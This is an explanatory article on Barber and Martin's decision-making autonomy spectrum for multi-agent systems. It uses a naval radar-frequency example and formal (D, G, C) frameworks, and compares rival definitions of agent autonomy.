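# Barber and Martin's Decision-Making Autonomy Spectrum for Groups of Agents

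## What problem was the framework meant to solve?

Barber and Martin's decision-making autonomy spectrum is a scheme for describing and changing how much control each agent in a group has over decisions. An agent here is a program, robot or person that pursues goals and can act on them. K. Suzanne Barber and Cheryl Martin developed the scheme at the University of Texas at Austin between the mid-1990s and 2006. Positions on the spectrum run from carrying out other agents' orders to deciding alone. An agent has a separate position for each goal it pursues, and it can change position while it works. Martin and Barber's 2006 journal article, *Adaptive decision-making frameworks for dynamic multi-agent organizational change*, gives the fullest account of the scheme and reports the main experiments.

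Barber and Martin designed the framework for groups of agents that have to settle who makes decisions for whom. An arrangement that works well at first may work badly when the group's circumstances change.

### Ships that interfere with each other

Much of the work used the example of a group of naval ships, each with a radar that sends out radio waves and picks up their echoes from distant objects. When two ships sail close together with their radars on similar frequencies, each radar also picks up the other's transmissions and cannot distinguish them from its own echoes, which makes real targets harder to detect. In Martin and Barber's experiments, a separate software agent controlled each radar's frequency, with the goal of minimizing interference within the group.

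A goal like that is too general to act on directly. Someone has to divide it into subgoals, smaller goals that serve it, such as moving one radar to a particular frequency and leaving its neighbour unchanged. Someone also has to carry out the subgoals. For Martin and Barber, making decisions about a goal means creating subgoals, choosing among them and allocating them to agents.

The ships form a multi-agent system, a set of agents that share an environment and affect one another's goals. A ship that changes frequency to escape one neighbour may land on the frequency of another. *Sensible Agents* (Barber, Goel and colleagues, 2000), a short paper accompanying a demonstration of the software, distinguishes an agent's local goal (keeping its own radars free of interference) from the system goal (keeping the whole group's radars free of it). The two goals can conflict, since the best frequency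 for one ship may interfere with the radars of all the others.

According to Barber and colleagues, a person using a rule-based program might need hours or days to find the best positions and frequencies for a typical group of ships, and the surroundings usually change much faster than that. The agents are quicker, but their information is limited. Each can sense how much interference affects its own radar, but not where it comes from. Each starts out knowing every ship's position and frequency, but this knowledge can become outdated as the ships move and change frequencies.

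The problem is who should choose the frequencies. If every agent chooses for itself, nobody has to wait for a message, but two agents may pick clashing frequencies. If one agent chooses for all of them, it can avoid clashes as far as its information is correct, but agents that lose contact with it can't get their frequencies. If they all work on a joint plan, the group can use what each agent knows, but it has to send more messages.

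The four levels of the spectrum describe an agent's place in arrangements like these. A command-driven agent takes no part in deciding how to pursue the goal and carries out what others decide. An agent in true consensus shares decisions equally with the other decision-makers, and all of them carry out the result. A locally autonomous agent decides alone about its own goal and gives no orders. A master decides alone, and at least one other agent must carry out its decisions.

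### Why designers fixed the structure in advance

Who decides for whom is one part of what researchers call an organizational structure. Martin and Barber use the term for the pattern of information, control and communication relationships among agents, along with the distribution of tasks, resources and capabilities. An organization is such a structure plus the particular agents who fill it. For the ships, the structure would include which agents can exchange messages, which of them choose frequencies and which must obey. The organization would also specify which ship gives the orders and which two follow them.

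Historically, the designer of a multi-agent system set each agent's level of autonomy before the system ran. *Supporting Dynamic Adaptive Autonomy for Agent-based Systems*, an early paper from the project presented at a manufacturing workshop in 1996, acknowledges that a single level is enough where the designer can predict the problems the agents will face. A fixed arrangement is also easier to build and run, because each agent needs only one way of planning and spends no time or messages on renegotiating its position.

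Often the designer never stated the arrangement explicitly, because it followed from how the programs worked. An agent whose code just waits for orders has no record that it is a follower, so it has nothing to change when following stops making sense. Martin and Barber wanted to give agents an explicit description of who decides, which they compare to a "knob to turn".

Barber and Martin had three kinds of failure in mind. An agent may break down, in which case the others could regroup without it. Communication may fail and leave an agent waiting for orders that never come, when it would do better to act on its own after a while. A collaboration may also perform badly even though nothing has broken, so that its members would gain by trying a different one. A designer can foresee some of these cases and write a special rule for each, but in a changeable environment the list of rules gets long,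 and an unforeseen case may still cause trouble.

### An idea from the study of companies

For the view that different conditions call for different structures, Martin and Barber went to research on human organizations. Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch had given it a formal statement in their 1967 book *Organization and Environment*, and it became the basis of what management scholars call contingency theory. As Martin and Barber present it, the theory makes three claims:

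1. There is no one best way to organize.
2. Not all ways of organizing are equally effective.
3. The best way to organize depends on environmental conditions.

All three claims are needed. The first would be true even if every structure worked equally well, in which case a designer might as well pick one and keep it. The second rules that out. The third ties the differences to conditions, so someone who knows the conditions has a basis for choosing.

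Even together, the three do not provide all that Barber and Martin needed. They justify matching the structure to the conditions at the start, but they justify changing it midway only if conditions change during operation and the gain from a new structure outweighs the effort of switching. Later researchers had extended the theory from designing organizations to changing them, and Martin and Barber build on that work. They acknowledge that the extra machinery may not be worthwhile where conditions hold steady or change faster than the agents can solve a problem.

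In their 2000 demonstration paper, Barber and colleagues rely heavily on an analogy between companies and software. They call it unreasonable to expect one structure to suit a changing situation at all times, and they cite human management as proof, since corporations often reorganize when conditions change. This argument is rather hasty, because corporations reorganize for many reasons, and their frequent reorganizations do not show that reorganizing helps them. It is also not obvious that a lesson about departments full of people applies to three programs tuning radars.

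The 2006 article is more careful and turns the analogy into two hypotheses that an experiment could refute. The first is that the best decision-making arrangement depends on the agents' situation. The second is that agents can do significantly better if they can change their arrangement during operation than if they keep the same one throughout. Both hypotheses held in the simulated radar system.

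### Replacing a member or changing who decides

Other researchers had already built agents that could recover from some failures by adapting their organization. Martin and Barber divide this work into reconfiguration, where a different agent takes over a place in an unchanged structure, and restructuring, where the structure itself changes.

Their main example of reconfiguration is STEAM, a general model of teamwork that Milind Tambe developed at the University of Southern California. In his 1997 paper *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, Tambe applied it to companies of up to eight attack helicopters in a military training simulator. On a typical mission, one or two scouts fly ahead to survey the battle position while the rest of the company waits for their report. In a version that predated STEAM, a lone scout crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely for its report.

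STEAM handled such cases with roles. A role is a set of activities that one member or subteam performs as part of the team's overall task. The designer specifies how the task depends on the roles. For instance, waiting while scouts survey the battle position requires both the scouts and the others to do their part. If the agents infer that a critical role has failed, they look for a substitute with the right capabilities, ruling out any candidate whose current duties are also critical. The substitute then announces the change to the team and drops any old duties that conflict with the new ones.

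Martin and Barber illustrate this procedure with the crashed scout. In Tambe's account, however, the company could not replace that scout. The agents recognized that the task had failed and returned to base instead of hovering forever. Substitution succeeded in a different case, where the initial orders had not assigned anyone to scout and one of the remaining subteams took the job.

Either way, this substitution doesn't change who controls decisions. STEAM relied on a team leader to start each joint activity, and a subordinate that disagreed still followed the leader's choice. A new scout therefore works under the same leader and on the same terms as the old one.

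In the ship example, one agent might assign frequencies to two others and then lose radio contact with them. Reconfiguration would put one of the two followers in the vacant post, so one agent would again give orders. Restructuring would also allow the two to decide together as equals, or each to choose its own frequency until contact returns. If the problem is the practice of giving orders, and not the particular agent who gave them, replacing that agent will not solve it.

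Restructuring had precedents too. Martin and Barber describe a system by Ishida, Gasser and Yokoo in which an overloaded agent splits into two and two idle agents merge into one. This balances a computing load well, but it would make little sense for a team of helicopters, because a helicopter cannot split in two. Barber and Martin wanted a way to restructure that did not depend on the application. They chose to represent only who makes decisions, which goals those decisions are about, and who must carry them out. They call this record a decision-making framework.

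When agents change their decision-making framework, they change only how control and authority are distributed among them. Their equipment, skills and communication links stay the same. The framework also does not specify how joint decision-makers reach agreement. Three agents with equal control could vote on rival proposals or negotiate until they settle on one, all under the same framework. Martin and Barber claim to be the first to let agents explicitly manipulate this distribution of control and authority while a system runs, but they do not extend that claim to adaptive organization in general.

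### The project and its names

The work came out of the Laboratory for Intelligent Processes and Systems, in the university's department of electrical and computer engineering. It was part of a larger project called Sensible Agents, which aimed to develop agents that consider both their own goals and those of the system around them. In 2000, the Texas Higher Education Coordinating Board, the National Science Foundation and the Naval Surface Warfare Center provided part of the funding. The naval funding may help explain the use of ships in the work.

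The first application, however, was manufacturing. The 1996 workshop paper proposed that agents in manufacturing systems should adapt their level of autonomy during operation, an ability it called Dynamic Adaptive Autonomy. A year later, Barber, Goel and colleagues (1997), in *Sensible agents*, described an architecture of five modules for each agent. One module planned actions, two modelled the agent itself and the other agents, one advised on resolving conflicts, and the autonomy reasoner chose autonomy levels. By the 2000 demonstration, a single "perspective modeler" had replaced the two modelling modules, and only the action planner contained knowledge specific to the application. In principle, then, the same autonomy reasoner could work for both radar agents and factory agents.

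An earlier demonstration paper, *Sensible Agents* (Barber, Goel and colleagues, 1999), still used the name Dynamic Adaptive Autonomy and described it as the project's fundamental technology. Barber and Martin kept that name in two 2001 articles, *Dynamic adaptive autonomy in multiagent systems* and another in the journal *Integrated Computer-Aided Engineering*. Martin's doctoral dissertation, dated May 2001, already used the new name in its title, *Adaptive decision-making frameworks for multi-agent systems*.

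The new name, Adaptive Decision-Making Frameworks (ADMF), then replaced the old one. *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions* (Barber and Martin, 2002) and the 2006 journal article both use it for the ability of agents to change their frameworks at run time.

The 2006 article also replaces the term "autonomy level," used in the earlier papers, with "decision-making interaction style." It keeps the levels themselves and the idea behind them, that an agent's autonomy is the degree to which its decisions about a goal are free from other agents' intervention. But the new term shifts attention from the single agent to the arrangement it belongs to. This is arguably the better focus, because an agent can be a master only if another agent is willing to take its orders.

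## What does it mean for an agent to be autonomous about one goal?

Barber and Martin needed a definition of autonomy that distinguishes an agent that gives orders from the agents that follow them. The everyday definition, a machine that runs without a person controlling it, doesn't do this. No person tunes the ships' radars, so all of the agents would count as autonomous, even if one of them chose every frequency and the others obeyed. In their 2002 paper, Barber and Martin start from the everyday idea and revise it each time it fails to fit a group of agents.

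### From freedom to the pursuit of goals

Many earlier researchers defined autonomy as freedom from human intervention, oversight or control. Barber and Martin accept that this suits a single program working for a single user. In a larger system, however, an agent may interact little with the user and much more with other agents. So they widen the definition to freedom from intervention, oversight or control by any other agent, human or not. Under this definition, a follower loses autonomy whether a program or a person commands it.

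If freedom were enough for autonomy, a rock would be highly autonomous, since nobody tells it what to do. Researchers generally also expect an autonomous agent to have goals, decide how to achieve them and act on its decisions. Barber and Martin add this requirement by defining autonomy as an agent's active use of its capabilities to pursue its goals without outside interference. A radar agent that has the goal of reducing radar interference but does nothing about it is not autonomous about that goal, even if it is left alone.

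### Three ways to intervene

The definition is now too strict, because no agent is free from every kind of intervention. Barber and Martin extend an argument by the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi and distinguish three things that other agents can do to an agent:

- They can change its environment. A ship that sails closer to another makes the interference on the other's radar worse.
- They can influence its beliefs by giving it information. A ship can report which frequency it is using.
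- They can determine its goals or tasks. One ship can order another to move to a particular frequency.

In slides for the same paper, Barber and Martin call the corresponding kinds of freedom environmental isolation, incredulity and self-determination.

A single message can affect an agent's environment, beliefs and tasks. For example, an order to change frequency travels through the environment, and the recipient comes to believe that the sender wants the change before it adopts the task. Barber and Martin classify an interaction by its main effect, so this order counts as determining a task. They admit that the main effect can be hard to judge, since goals, beliefs and environment affect one another and an observer may not know how the agent's program works. They leave a reliable method of classification to future work.

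Whether a message is an order depends on the sender's authority over the recipient, not on the wording. "Move to frequency 7" is an order from a ship with that authority and only a suggestion from any other ship. An agent with authority can assign a task without convincing anyone that it is worth doing. Barber and Martin mention coalition leaders, military commanders and employers as examples.

Barber and Martin's definition counts only the determination of goals and tasks. They probably leave out changes to the environment because, if a neighbour's approach reduced an agent's autonomy, every ship would constantly be reducing the autonomy of every other, whoever gave the orders. The measure would then no longer track what they wanted to adjust. An approaching ship makes the agent's problem harder, but the agent still decides what to do about it. In their 2006 article, Martin and Barber state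 without qualification that modifying an agent's environment does not alter its autonomy. This is too strong for extreme cases. A ship that jams every frequency except one leaves its neighbour with nothing to decide, which has the same effect as ordering it to use the remaining frequency.

After settling on one kind of intervention, Barber and Martin drop "oversight" and "control" from the definition. They argue that oversight could make a difference only by determining the agent's goals or tasks, which "intervention" already covers. This argument is a bit quick, because a supervisor might let an agent make its own plans but be able to veto any of them. The supervisor clearly has a part in the decision, but it is unclear how much autonomy the agent has left, or whether a veto that is never used reduces it at all. Martin and Barber acknowledge part of the difficulty in 2006, when they list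 veto power and "check-off requirements" among the things that future versions of their notation might represent.

### An agent that nobody orders

An agent's beliefs are harder to leave out of a definition of autonomy than its environment is. Suppose that a radar agent takes orders from nobody and can use any of five frequencies. Another agent wants it on frequency 5 and, instead of giving an order, reports that nearby ships are using the other four. The report may be false, or it may be true but omit that those ships are about to leave. The radar agent considers the report and chooses frequency 5. An order would have had the same result, yet by Barber and Martin's definition the radar agent is locally autonomous and has complete control of the decision.

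Martin and Barber answer cases like this by arguing that an agent's own program must always interpret what others tell it, however directly they can feed information into its belief system. At some basic level, then, every agent is already free from intervention in its beliefs. An agent that accepts tasks from others while it is running does not have the same freedom about its goals. Martin and Barber conclude that influence over beliefs affects autonomy only indirectly.

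This reply does not work as it stands, because an agent has to interpret orders too. Suppose one program automatically adopts any task its superior sends, and another automatically believes any report it receives. Both have to process the message, and neither has any real chance of resisting it. If processing the message is enough to make the second program free, it should be enough to make the first one free as well.

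Nowostawski and Purvis (2007), in *The Concept of Autonomy in Distributed Computation and Multi-agent Systems*, define autonomy in a way that can lead to the opposite conclusion about the misled agent. They treat an agent as a computation that turns input data into output data. Under their definition, agent B controls agent A in a given context if B can write to every data source that A uses there. A is relatively autonomous if no single agent can do this, and absolutely autonomous if all the other agents together cannot do it.

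Controlling an agent's information can amount to controlling the agent. If A's program always produces the same output from the same input, and B knows the program, B can obtain any output A is capable of producing by choosing the right input. A still interprets everything it receives, but B can work out the interpretation in advance.

This definition fails to distinguish an honest supplier of information from a deceitful one, since both can write to all of the agent's inputs. It also makes relative autonomy too easy to achieve. An agent that depends on a rival for all its knowledge of other ships would qualify if it used its own clock. In practice, it matters whether the independent source helps the agent check what others tell it. The radar agents have such a source, because each can sense the interference on its own radar. If another agent reports that frequency 3 is busy, the radar agent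 can try frequency 3 and find out. An agent with no such check gains very little from being able to interpret its messages.

Philosophers have a similar difficulty with human autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* points out that everyone who governs themselves is subject to outside influences, but that some influences make "a mockery of our authority" over our own actions. A person can make a decision without really being in control, and the same seems true of the misled radar agent.

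The definition has a better defence, which Martin and Barber do not quite give. They wanted to describe an arrangement that agents can agree on and later change, as when one agent agrees to obey another and then withdraws. Believing bad reports is not such an arrangement, and changing the agent's autonomy level would not fix it. If the misled agent became master, it would act on the same reports and mislead its followers as well. It needs to check its sources. In the Sensible Agents software, a separate module called the perspective modeler did this by evaluating the certainty of incoming data and the reputation of whoever supplied it.

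So the definition can reasonably leave out beliefs, as long as something else in the system protects them. But a locally autonomous agent is not necessarily free from manipulation.

### The thermostat

So far, an agent is either autonomous or not. Barber and Martin think it is more useful to allow degrees, because another agent may dictate a whole plan or only have a say in it. They also point out that an agent often has several goals, some implicit, and that other agents may intervene in some but not others. For example, a ship's agent might freely choose its radar frequency while following another ship's orders about where to sail. Calling this agent half autonomous would be misleading, because it is not half autonomous about either goal.

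These two changes complete the definition. When an agent is actively using its capabilities to pursue a goal, its degree of autonomy about that goal is the degree to which the process of deciding how to pursue it "is free from intervention by any other agent".

The definition covers how an agent pursues a goal but not where the goal came from, and it gives no unit for measuring the degree of autonomy. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, in *Autonomy*, read Barber and Martin's earlier work as limiting an agent's autonomy in proportion to the number of agents that share the decision, so that one of two equal partners would have more autonomy than one of ten. The 2002 wording permits this reading but does not require it.

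Barber and Martin use a thermostat as an example. People disagree about whether a thermostat is autonomous, and Barber and Martin think the dispute is about which of its goals matters most. A thermostat autonomously keeps a room within a temperature range. It turns the heater on when the room gets too cold and off when the room is warm enough, and nobody intervenes in those decisions. But it does not autonomously choose its set point, the target temperature. People who agree on both points can still disagree about how much each goal should count when judging whether the thermostat is autonomous overall.

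The thermostat example doesn't quite fit the definition, which strictly speaking applies only to goals that the agent actively pursues. An ordinary thermostat doesn't try to choose a set point, so it would have no degree of autonomy about that goal, not even a low one.

The thermostat example works better if the larger goal is to keep the people in the room comfortable. One of them decides that 20 degrees would be comfortable, and the thermostat carries out this decision. The thermostat is therefore command-driven about comfort but locally autonomous about holding the room at 20 degrees. Similarly, a radar agent ordered to use frequency 7 is command-driven about reducing interference, but it may decide for itself how to retune its transmitter. An agent's level of autonomy therefore means little unless one knows which goal it refers to.

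Other ways of grading autonomy treat the thermostat quite differently. *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, a paper from control engineering, makes a system's level depend on the goals it achieves and the uncertainties it copes with:

Level of autonomy = (measure of the set of goals) × (measure of the set of uncertainties)

One way to score a system's autonomy is by the goals it can achieve, the uncertainties it faces, and how little outside help it needs. A thermostat would score low because it has one simple goal and faces few uncertainties. A building controller that also managed humidity and energy costs, and kept working through equipment failures, would score higher. By Barber and Martin's definition, both devices could be fully autonomous about temperature, because the definition requires only that nobody intervenes.

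Nowostawski and Purvis compare the thermostat with a bacterium. A thermostat controls the heater that almost entirely determines the temperature around it, while a bacterium has no such control and must cope with highly unpredictable surroundings. They link autonomy to this unpredictability and hold that a process has no autonomy for an observer who can predict it completely. Barber and Martin don't require unpredictability, so in their account a radar agent can decide alone even if its designer could predict every choice it makes.

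A buyer comparing controllers would probably find the engineering formula more useful than Barber and Martin's definition, because the formula reflects how demanding a job each controller can do unaided. The formula would not help someone deciding which of three identical radar agents should choose the frequencies, since all three would get the same score.

### Does the agent need goals of its own?

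Luck and colleagues have a stricter idea of autonomy, under which a thermostat has none. The word comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and they take this to mean that an autonomous agent makes its own rules for living, or in their terms generates its own goals. An agent can have complete control over how it pursues every goal and still have no say in what those goals are. It seems strange to call such an agent fully autonomous.

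Their theory explains where goals come from. An autonomous agent has motivations, which are lasting preferences or drives that give it reasons to adopt particular goals. Greed, for example, is a motivation rather than a goal because it does not specify a state of affairs to bring about, but it may lead to the goal of robbing a bank. The strength of a motivation may vary, as hunger does when an agent goes without food. The agent selects the goals that best serve its motivations from a store of known goals, taking account of the goals it already has.

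Luck and colleagues define an agent broadly, as any object that serves a goal. Even a cup counts as an agent while someone is using it to hold tea, though its goal comes from the tea drinker. If every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would go back forever. Some agents must therefore generate their own goals, and Luck and colleagues call only those agents "autonomous". This is a serious argument for their usage, because any account of how goals pass between agents will need to distinguish agents that generate goals from those that only receive them.

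Luck and colleagues think that depending on others does not reduce an agent's autonomy. In one of their examples, Michael needs to write a paper that he cannot complete alone, so he asks Steve for help. Michael depends on Steve for the result, but the goal is still his own. Steve is autonomous too, and may refuse. An autonomous agent can even choose to let another agent supervise it, as people do when they defer to an expert. Barber and Martin would call this agent command-driven for that goal, while Luck and colleagues would consider it as autonomous as before.

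Much of this disagreement is about the word "autonomy". Whether an agent generated a goal and whether it decides how to pursue that goal are separate facts, and a designer could record both. Luck and colleagues accept that independence is a valuable practical approximation to autonomy, and say it matters little what we call autonomy as long as the agents are robust and flexible enough. Martin and Barber assume that an agent's reasons for adopting a goal may have nothing to do with how it then shares the decisions about pursuing it. The agents in their radar experiments could all work alone and could choose to give up control when this improved performance, which is the kind of choice that Luck and colleagues say an autonomous agent can make.

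The difference would still matter to someone building the agents. Agents that generate their own goals need motivations, a store of possible goals and a way of comparing them, none of which the radar agents need. It would also be harder to get agents that generate their own goals to take on work. In Luck and colleagues' theory, one agent has to persuade or negotiate with another to get it to adopt a goal. In Martin and Barber's scheme, an agent that has committed itself to carrying out others' decisions must accept the tasks they assign or face a penalty for breaking the commitment. Luck and colleagues warn that their strong form of autonomy could be very dangerous in military uses such as missile control. For such uses, a designer would probably want agents that decide how to pursue a goal but never which goals to have.

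### What an agent can do and what it may do

Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues, who study how people and machines work together, doubt that autonomy can be measured on a single scale. They distinguish self-sufficiency, which is what an agent can do without help, from self-directedness, which is what others permit or require it to do. An agent may have a great deal of one and very little of the other.

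Two thermostats illustrate the objection. One may run its heater at any hour, but the heater is too weak to get the room above 15 degrees in winter. The other has a powerful heater, but the landlord has fitted a timer that blocks it after midnight. There is no good answer to which is more autonomous, because the first is limited by what it can do and the second by what it is allowed to do.

Even when two agents have equal capabilities, their permissions are not always comparable. If one radar agent may use frequencies 1 to 3 and another may use 1 to 5, the second has more freedom because it may use every frequency the first may use, plus two more. But if one may use frequencies 1 to 3 and the other 4 to 6, neither set contains the other. Having the same number of frequencies doesn't make the agents equally free, because a frequency that is clear of interference is worth more than one that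 is not.

Barber and Martin can answer part of Bradshaw and colleagues' objection. They call control over decisions the primary dimension of autonomy, but do not claim it is the only one. Control is also easier to rank than permissions, because an agent can have none, some or all of the control over the decision for a particular goal. All the agents in the 2006 experiments had the same abilities and resources, so differences in capability could not affect the results. If Bradshaw and colleagues only want to use the word "autonomy" more broadly than Barber and Martin do, there is little to argue about.

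The landlord's timer is harder to classify, and here the disagreement would change a design. The landlord assigns the thermostat no task and takes no part in its day-to-day decisions. One could still call the timer an intervention in the decision process, but a record of who decides and who must obey would show the thermostat as locally autonomous both before and after the landlord fitted it. A designer who wanted to bar certain radars from certain frequencies would therefore have to keep a separate record of permissions.

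Agents in a group may differ in information and skill, and making one of them the master gives it the right to decide without making it able to decide well. Agents that change their own autonomy levels would need some way to check that another agent has the necessary information and skill before handing control to it.

### Autonomous from whom?

Barber and Martin measure an agent's freedom from "any other agent", without distinguishing among those agents. In a 2001 workshop paper that Luck and colleagues describe, Sviatoslav Brainov and Henry Hexmoor distinguished three kinds of autonomy: from the agent's user, from its environment and from the other members of its group.

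Suppose one radar agent on a ship obeys an officer on board and ignores the other ships, while another obeys a neighbouring ship and ignores the officer. Both are command-driven about their frequencies, but the difference in whom they obey would matter a great deal to the officer, and to anyone trying to work out afterwards who was responsible for a bad choice.

Carabelea, Boissier and Florea (2004), in *Autonomy in Multi-agent Systems*, sorted the existing definitions of autonomy and proposed a comprehensive one. Nowostawski and Purvis quote a definition by Carabelea and colleagues that is relative in the same way. An agent is autonomous with respect to another agent, about a particular matter and in a particular context, if the other does not impose the first agent's behaviour there. *Autonomy Reconsidered*, a more recent discussion of human-robot teams, quotes Hexmoor's remark that autonomy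 is "a social notion". But Hexmoor (2002), in *A model of absolute autonomy and power*, also proposed an absolute sense, in which autonomy is an agent's liberty over its own preferences.

The disagreement with Barber and Martin over users and teammates is mostly about terminology. The name of a level doesn't show who gives the orders, but a decision-making framework lists the decision-makers, who can include people. A designer could therefore check the framework to see how far an agent is free from its user.

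According to Luck and colleagues, Brainov and Hexmoor hold that an agent's autonomy from its environment varies with how predictable that environment is. Nowostawski and Purvis reject the idea of autonomy from the environment, arguing that everything an agent takes in comes from its environment, including messages from users and other agents. Brainov and Hexmoor's view still has some appeal, because an agent surrounded by ships that keep changing frequency may have to abandon each plan before finishing it, and in an ordinary sense it has less control over what happens than an agent in a stable environment.

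Barber and Martin treat an agent's surroundings as part of its situation. The surroundings may affect how well an autonomy level works, but they do not determine the level. To test whether the best level depends on the situation, Barber and Martin had to hold the level fixed while they varied the situation. If unpredictable surroundings lowered an agent's autonomy by definition, changing the situation would also change the level, and the experiment could not separate the effects of the two.

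## What are the four levels, and how is each defined?

An agent's level is its place in a decision-making framework, the record of who decides about a goal and who must carry out the decisions. Martin and Barber write a framework as three sets, (D, G, C):

- D holds the decision-makers, the agents that decide how to pursue the goals in G.
- G, the focus, holds the goals that the decisions are about.
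- C, the authority-over constraint, holds the agents that have committed themselves to carrying out the decisions.

The three sets follow from the definition of autonomy. The record needs a list of those who take part in a decision because autonomy depends on who intervenes in it. It has to include the goal because an agent can have a different degree of autonomy for each one. It also needs a list of the agents that have agreed to accept tasks, because the intervention that counts is assigning them.

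An agent can belong to D, to C or to both. If one ship's agent chooses frequencies for itself and a neighbour, it belongs to both D and C, and the neighbour's agent belongs only to C. Each participating agent keeps its own copy of the record, which may be incomplete. For example, an agent that only takes orders may not know which other agents take them.

### The conditions

In each agent's copy, a₀ stands for the agent itself and a₁, a₂ and so on for the others. The symbol ∈ means "is in", ∉ means "is not in", and |D| is the number of agents in D. Martin and Barber give these conditions for a₀'s level:

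- Command-driven: a₀ ∉ D, and a₀ ∈ C. The agent takes no part in the decisions but must carry them out.
- True consensus: |D| > 1 and a₀ ∈ D; all the agents in D have equal power; |D| = |C|, and every agent in D is also in C. The agent decides together with at least one equal, and the agents that decide are exactly the ones that carry out the result.
- Locally autonomous: |D| = 1 and a₀ ∈ D; |G| = 1, and the goal in G is one of a₀'s own; |C| = 1 and a₀ ∈ C. The agent decides alone about a single goal of its own and does the work itself.
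- Master: |D| = 1 and a₀ ∈ D; and there is some aᵢ ∈ C, where aᵢ is an agent other than a₀. The agent decides alone, and at least one other agent must carry out its decisions.

For true consensus, the last two requirements together mean that D and C are the same set. In the 2006 article, the requirement of equal power is met automatically because D is a list of names without weights.

A master need not be in C, so it can give orders without doing any of the work. It can decide about its own goals, other agents' goals, or both.

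The conditions for local autonomy are oddly strict by comparison. If an agent makes a single plan for both its frequency and its position, consults nobody and carries out the plan itself, it is not locally autonomous, because G contains two goals. It is not a master either, because it has no followers. Yet it is as free as if it had planned for the two goals separately. This is probably an oversight, and a designer could fix it by allowing G to contain any number of the agent's own goals.

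*Goal and Responsibility Allocation in Sensible Agent-Based Systems* (McKay and Barber, 1998), an earlier paper from the same laboratory, defined the command-driven level more narrowly. It distinguished the levels mainly by which agent owns a goal and which agent plans for it. A locally autonomous agent owns its goal and plans for it, while a command-driven agent owns a goal but has handed the planning and the allocation of subgoals to a master.

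The 2006 conditions require the goal to be the agent's own only for local autonomy. If one ship's agent can order another ship out of its way, the second ship's agent is command-driven for a goal that may not be its own. This classification is useful in practice because the second agent has promised to obey, and the record should include that promise. But it does not fit well with the definition of autonomy, which covers only goals the agent pursues.

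### Why two levels share one end

When an agent is locally autonomous or a master, D contains only a₀, so no other agent intervenes in the decision and a₀'s autonomy about the goal is complete. A master's followers give up control over their decisions, but this doesn't make the master's own decisions any freer.

For this reason, Barber and colleagues put "locally autonomous/master" at one end of the spectrum as a single category, with command-driven at the other end and consensus in between. In 2006, Martin and Barber also counted three categories, although they kept separate conditions for locally autonomous and master. McKay and Barber had listed four levels, with master last, but this does not make master the highest level, because the spectrum does not measure power over others.

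A master arguably has more control over its own goal than a locally autonomous agent does. If every frequency is taken, a locally autonomous agent can only keep looking or risk a clash, while a master can move its followers to make room. This advantage comes from the master's ability to change its surroundings. Barber and Martin exclude an agent's surroundings from its autonomy altogether, so their position is at least consistent.

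### One agent with three levels

Suppose that three ships sail together, with agents a₀, a₁ and a₂. Each agent has three goals: to choose a radar frequency that avoids interference (f), to keep a suitable position in the group (p) and to maintain its ship's equipment (m). A subscript shows whose goal it is, so f₀ is a₀'s frequency goal. Agent a₁ chooses all the frequencies, the three agents settle their positions together, and each looks after its own maintenance. Three frameworks apply to a₀'s goals:

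- Frequency: ({a₁}, {f₀, f₁, f₂}, {a₀, a₁, a₂})
- Position: ({a₀, a₁, a₂}, {p₀, p₁, p₂}, {a₀, a₁, a₂})
- Maintenance: ({a₀}, {m₀}, {a₀})

For its frequency, a₀ is in C but not in D, so it is command-driven. For its position, C and D have the same three members, including a₀, so a₀ is in true consensus. For its maintenance, a₀ is the only agent in either set and the one goal is its own, so it is locally autonomous.

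Applying the conditions to the other agents in place of a₀ gives their levels from the same records. For frequency, a₁ is the master because it decides alone and others must obey, while a₂ is command-driven like a₀.

With the maintenance frameworks of the other two ships, there are five frameworks, which together cover nine goals. Martin and Barber call the set of all frameworks in force at one time the global framework. It must cover every goal in the system. A goal that nobody decides about gets a null framework, in which D and C are empty.

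Giving a₀ different levels for frequency and position creates a difficulty. If the three agents agree to sail closer together, the frequencies that a₁ has chosen may no longer prevent interference. Neither framework covers this connection between position and frequency.

Martin and Barber connect goals by putting them in the same G, which requires the decision-makers to satisfy all of them at once. The agents could therefore put all six frequency and position goals into one framework. But a framework has only one D and one C, so a₀ would have to hold the same level for frequency and position. Where goals affect each other, the group can either decide about them separately and risk conflicting decisions, or decide about them together and give up having a level for each. This choice did not arise in the radar experiments because each agent had only one goal.

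### Two agents that decide and one that obeys

Now suppose that a₀ and a₁ choose all three frequencies together, as equals, and a₂ must accept the result:

({a₀, a₁}, {f₀, f₁, f₂}, {a₀, a₁, a₂})

Agent a₂ is command-driven, but a₀ is not, because it is in D. Agent a₀ is also neither locally autonomous nor a master, because D has two members, and it is not in true consensus, because C has three. None of the four names applies to a₁ either. Both agents fit the 2006 article's short description of true consensus, in which an agent shares control equally with all the other decision-makers, but the formal conditions exclude them.

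The arrangement isn't rare. For a single goal of a₀'s in a group of three, there are seven possible non-empty sets of decision-makers and seven ways to choose who carries out the decisions, which makes 49 possible frameworks. Agent a₀ takes part in 40 of them. It is command-driven in 12, a master in 6, in true consensus in 3 and locally autonomous in 1. In the other 18, its role has no name. A designer would probably never want some of those 18, but it is quite ordinary for a pair of senior ships to direct a third.

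The gap arises because the names combine whether a decision-maker decides alone with whether anyone else has to obey. An agent that decides alone is locally autonomous if it has no followers and a master if it does. Agents that decide jointly are in true consensus if they have no followers, but there is no name for them if they do, though "joint master" would work.

The triple records the arrangement even without a name, and Martin and Barber introduce the names mainly because they are easier to talk about than sets. However, they also want an agent to use its style to find a suitable planning algorithm, and an agent that looked up its algorithm by name would find nothing under joint master. This problem did not arise in their experiments because every agent held one of the named positions.

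### The scale from 0 to 1

In the slides for their 2002 paper, Barber and Martin draw the spectrum as a line from 0 to 1, with command-driven at 0 and locally autonomous/master at 1. True consensus lies between them and has no number.

An agent at 0 has no part in the decision, and an agent at 1 makes the whole decision. Values in between are harder to interpret because Luck and colleagues, who base their interpretation on a 1999 article by Barber and Martin, give no formula for how a consensus member's autonomy shrinks as more agents share the decision. The simplest formula is 1/|D|, which gives each member an autonomy of 1/2 in a group of two and 1/3 in a group of three.

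Other papers from the period are compatible with this formula but don't establish it. The 2000 demonstration paper by Barber and colleagues draws the spectrum without numbers and describes each member of a consensus group as playing "an equal part" in choosing frequencies. Barber and Martin (2001) describe a spectrum that runs from command-driven through consensus to locally autonomous/master. An equal part of one decision could well mean 1/3 for each of three agents, but it could also mean that every consensus group, whatever its size, sits at the same point on the spectrum.

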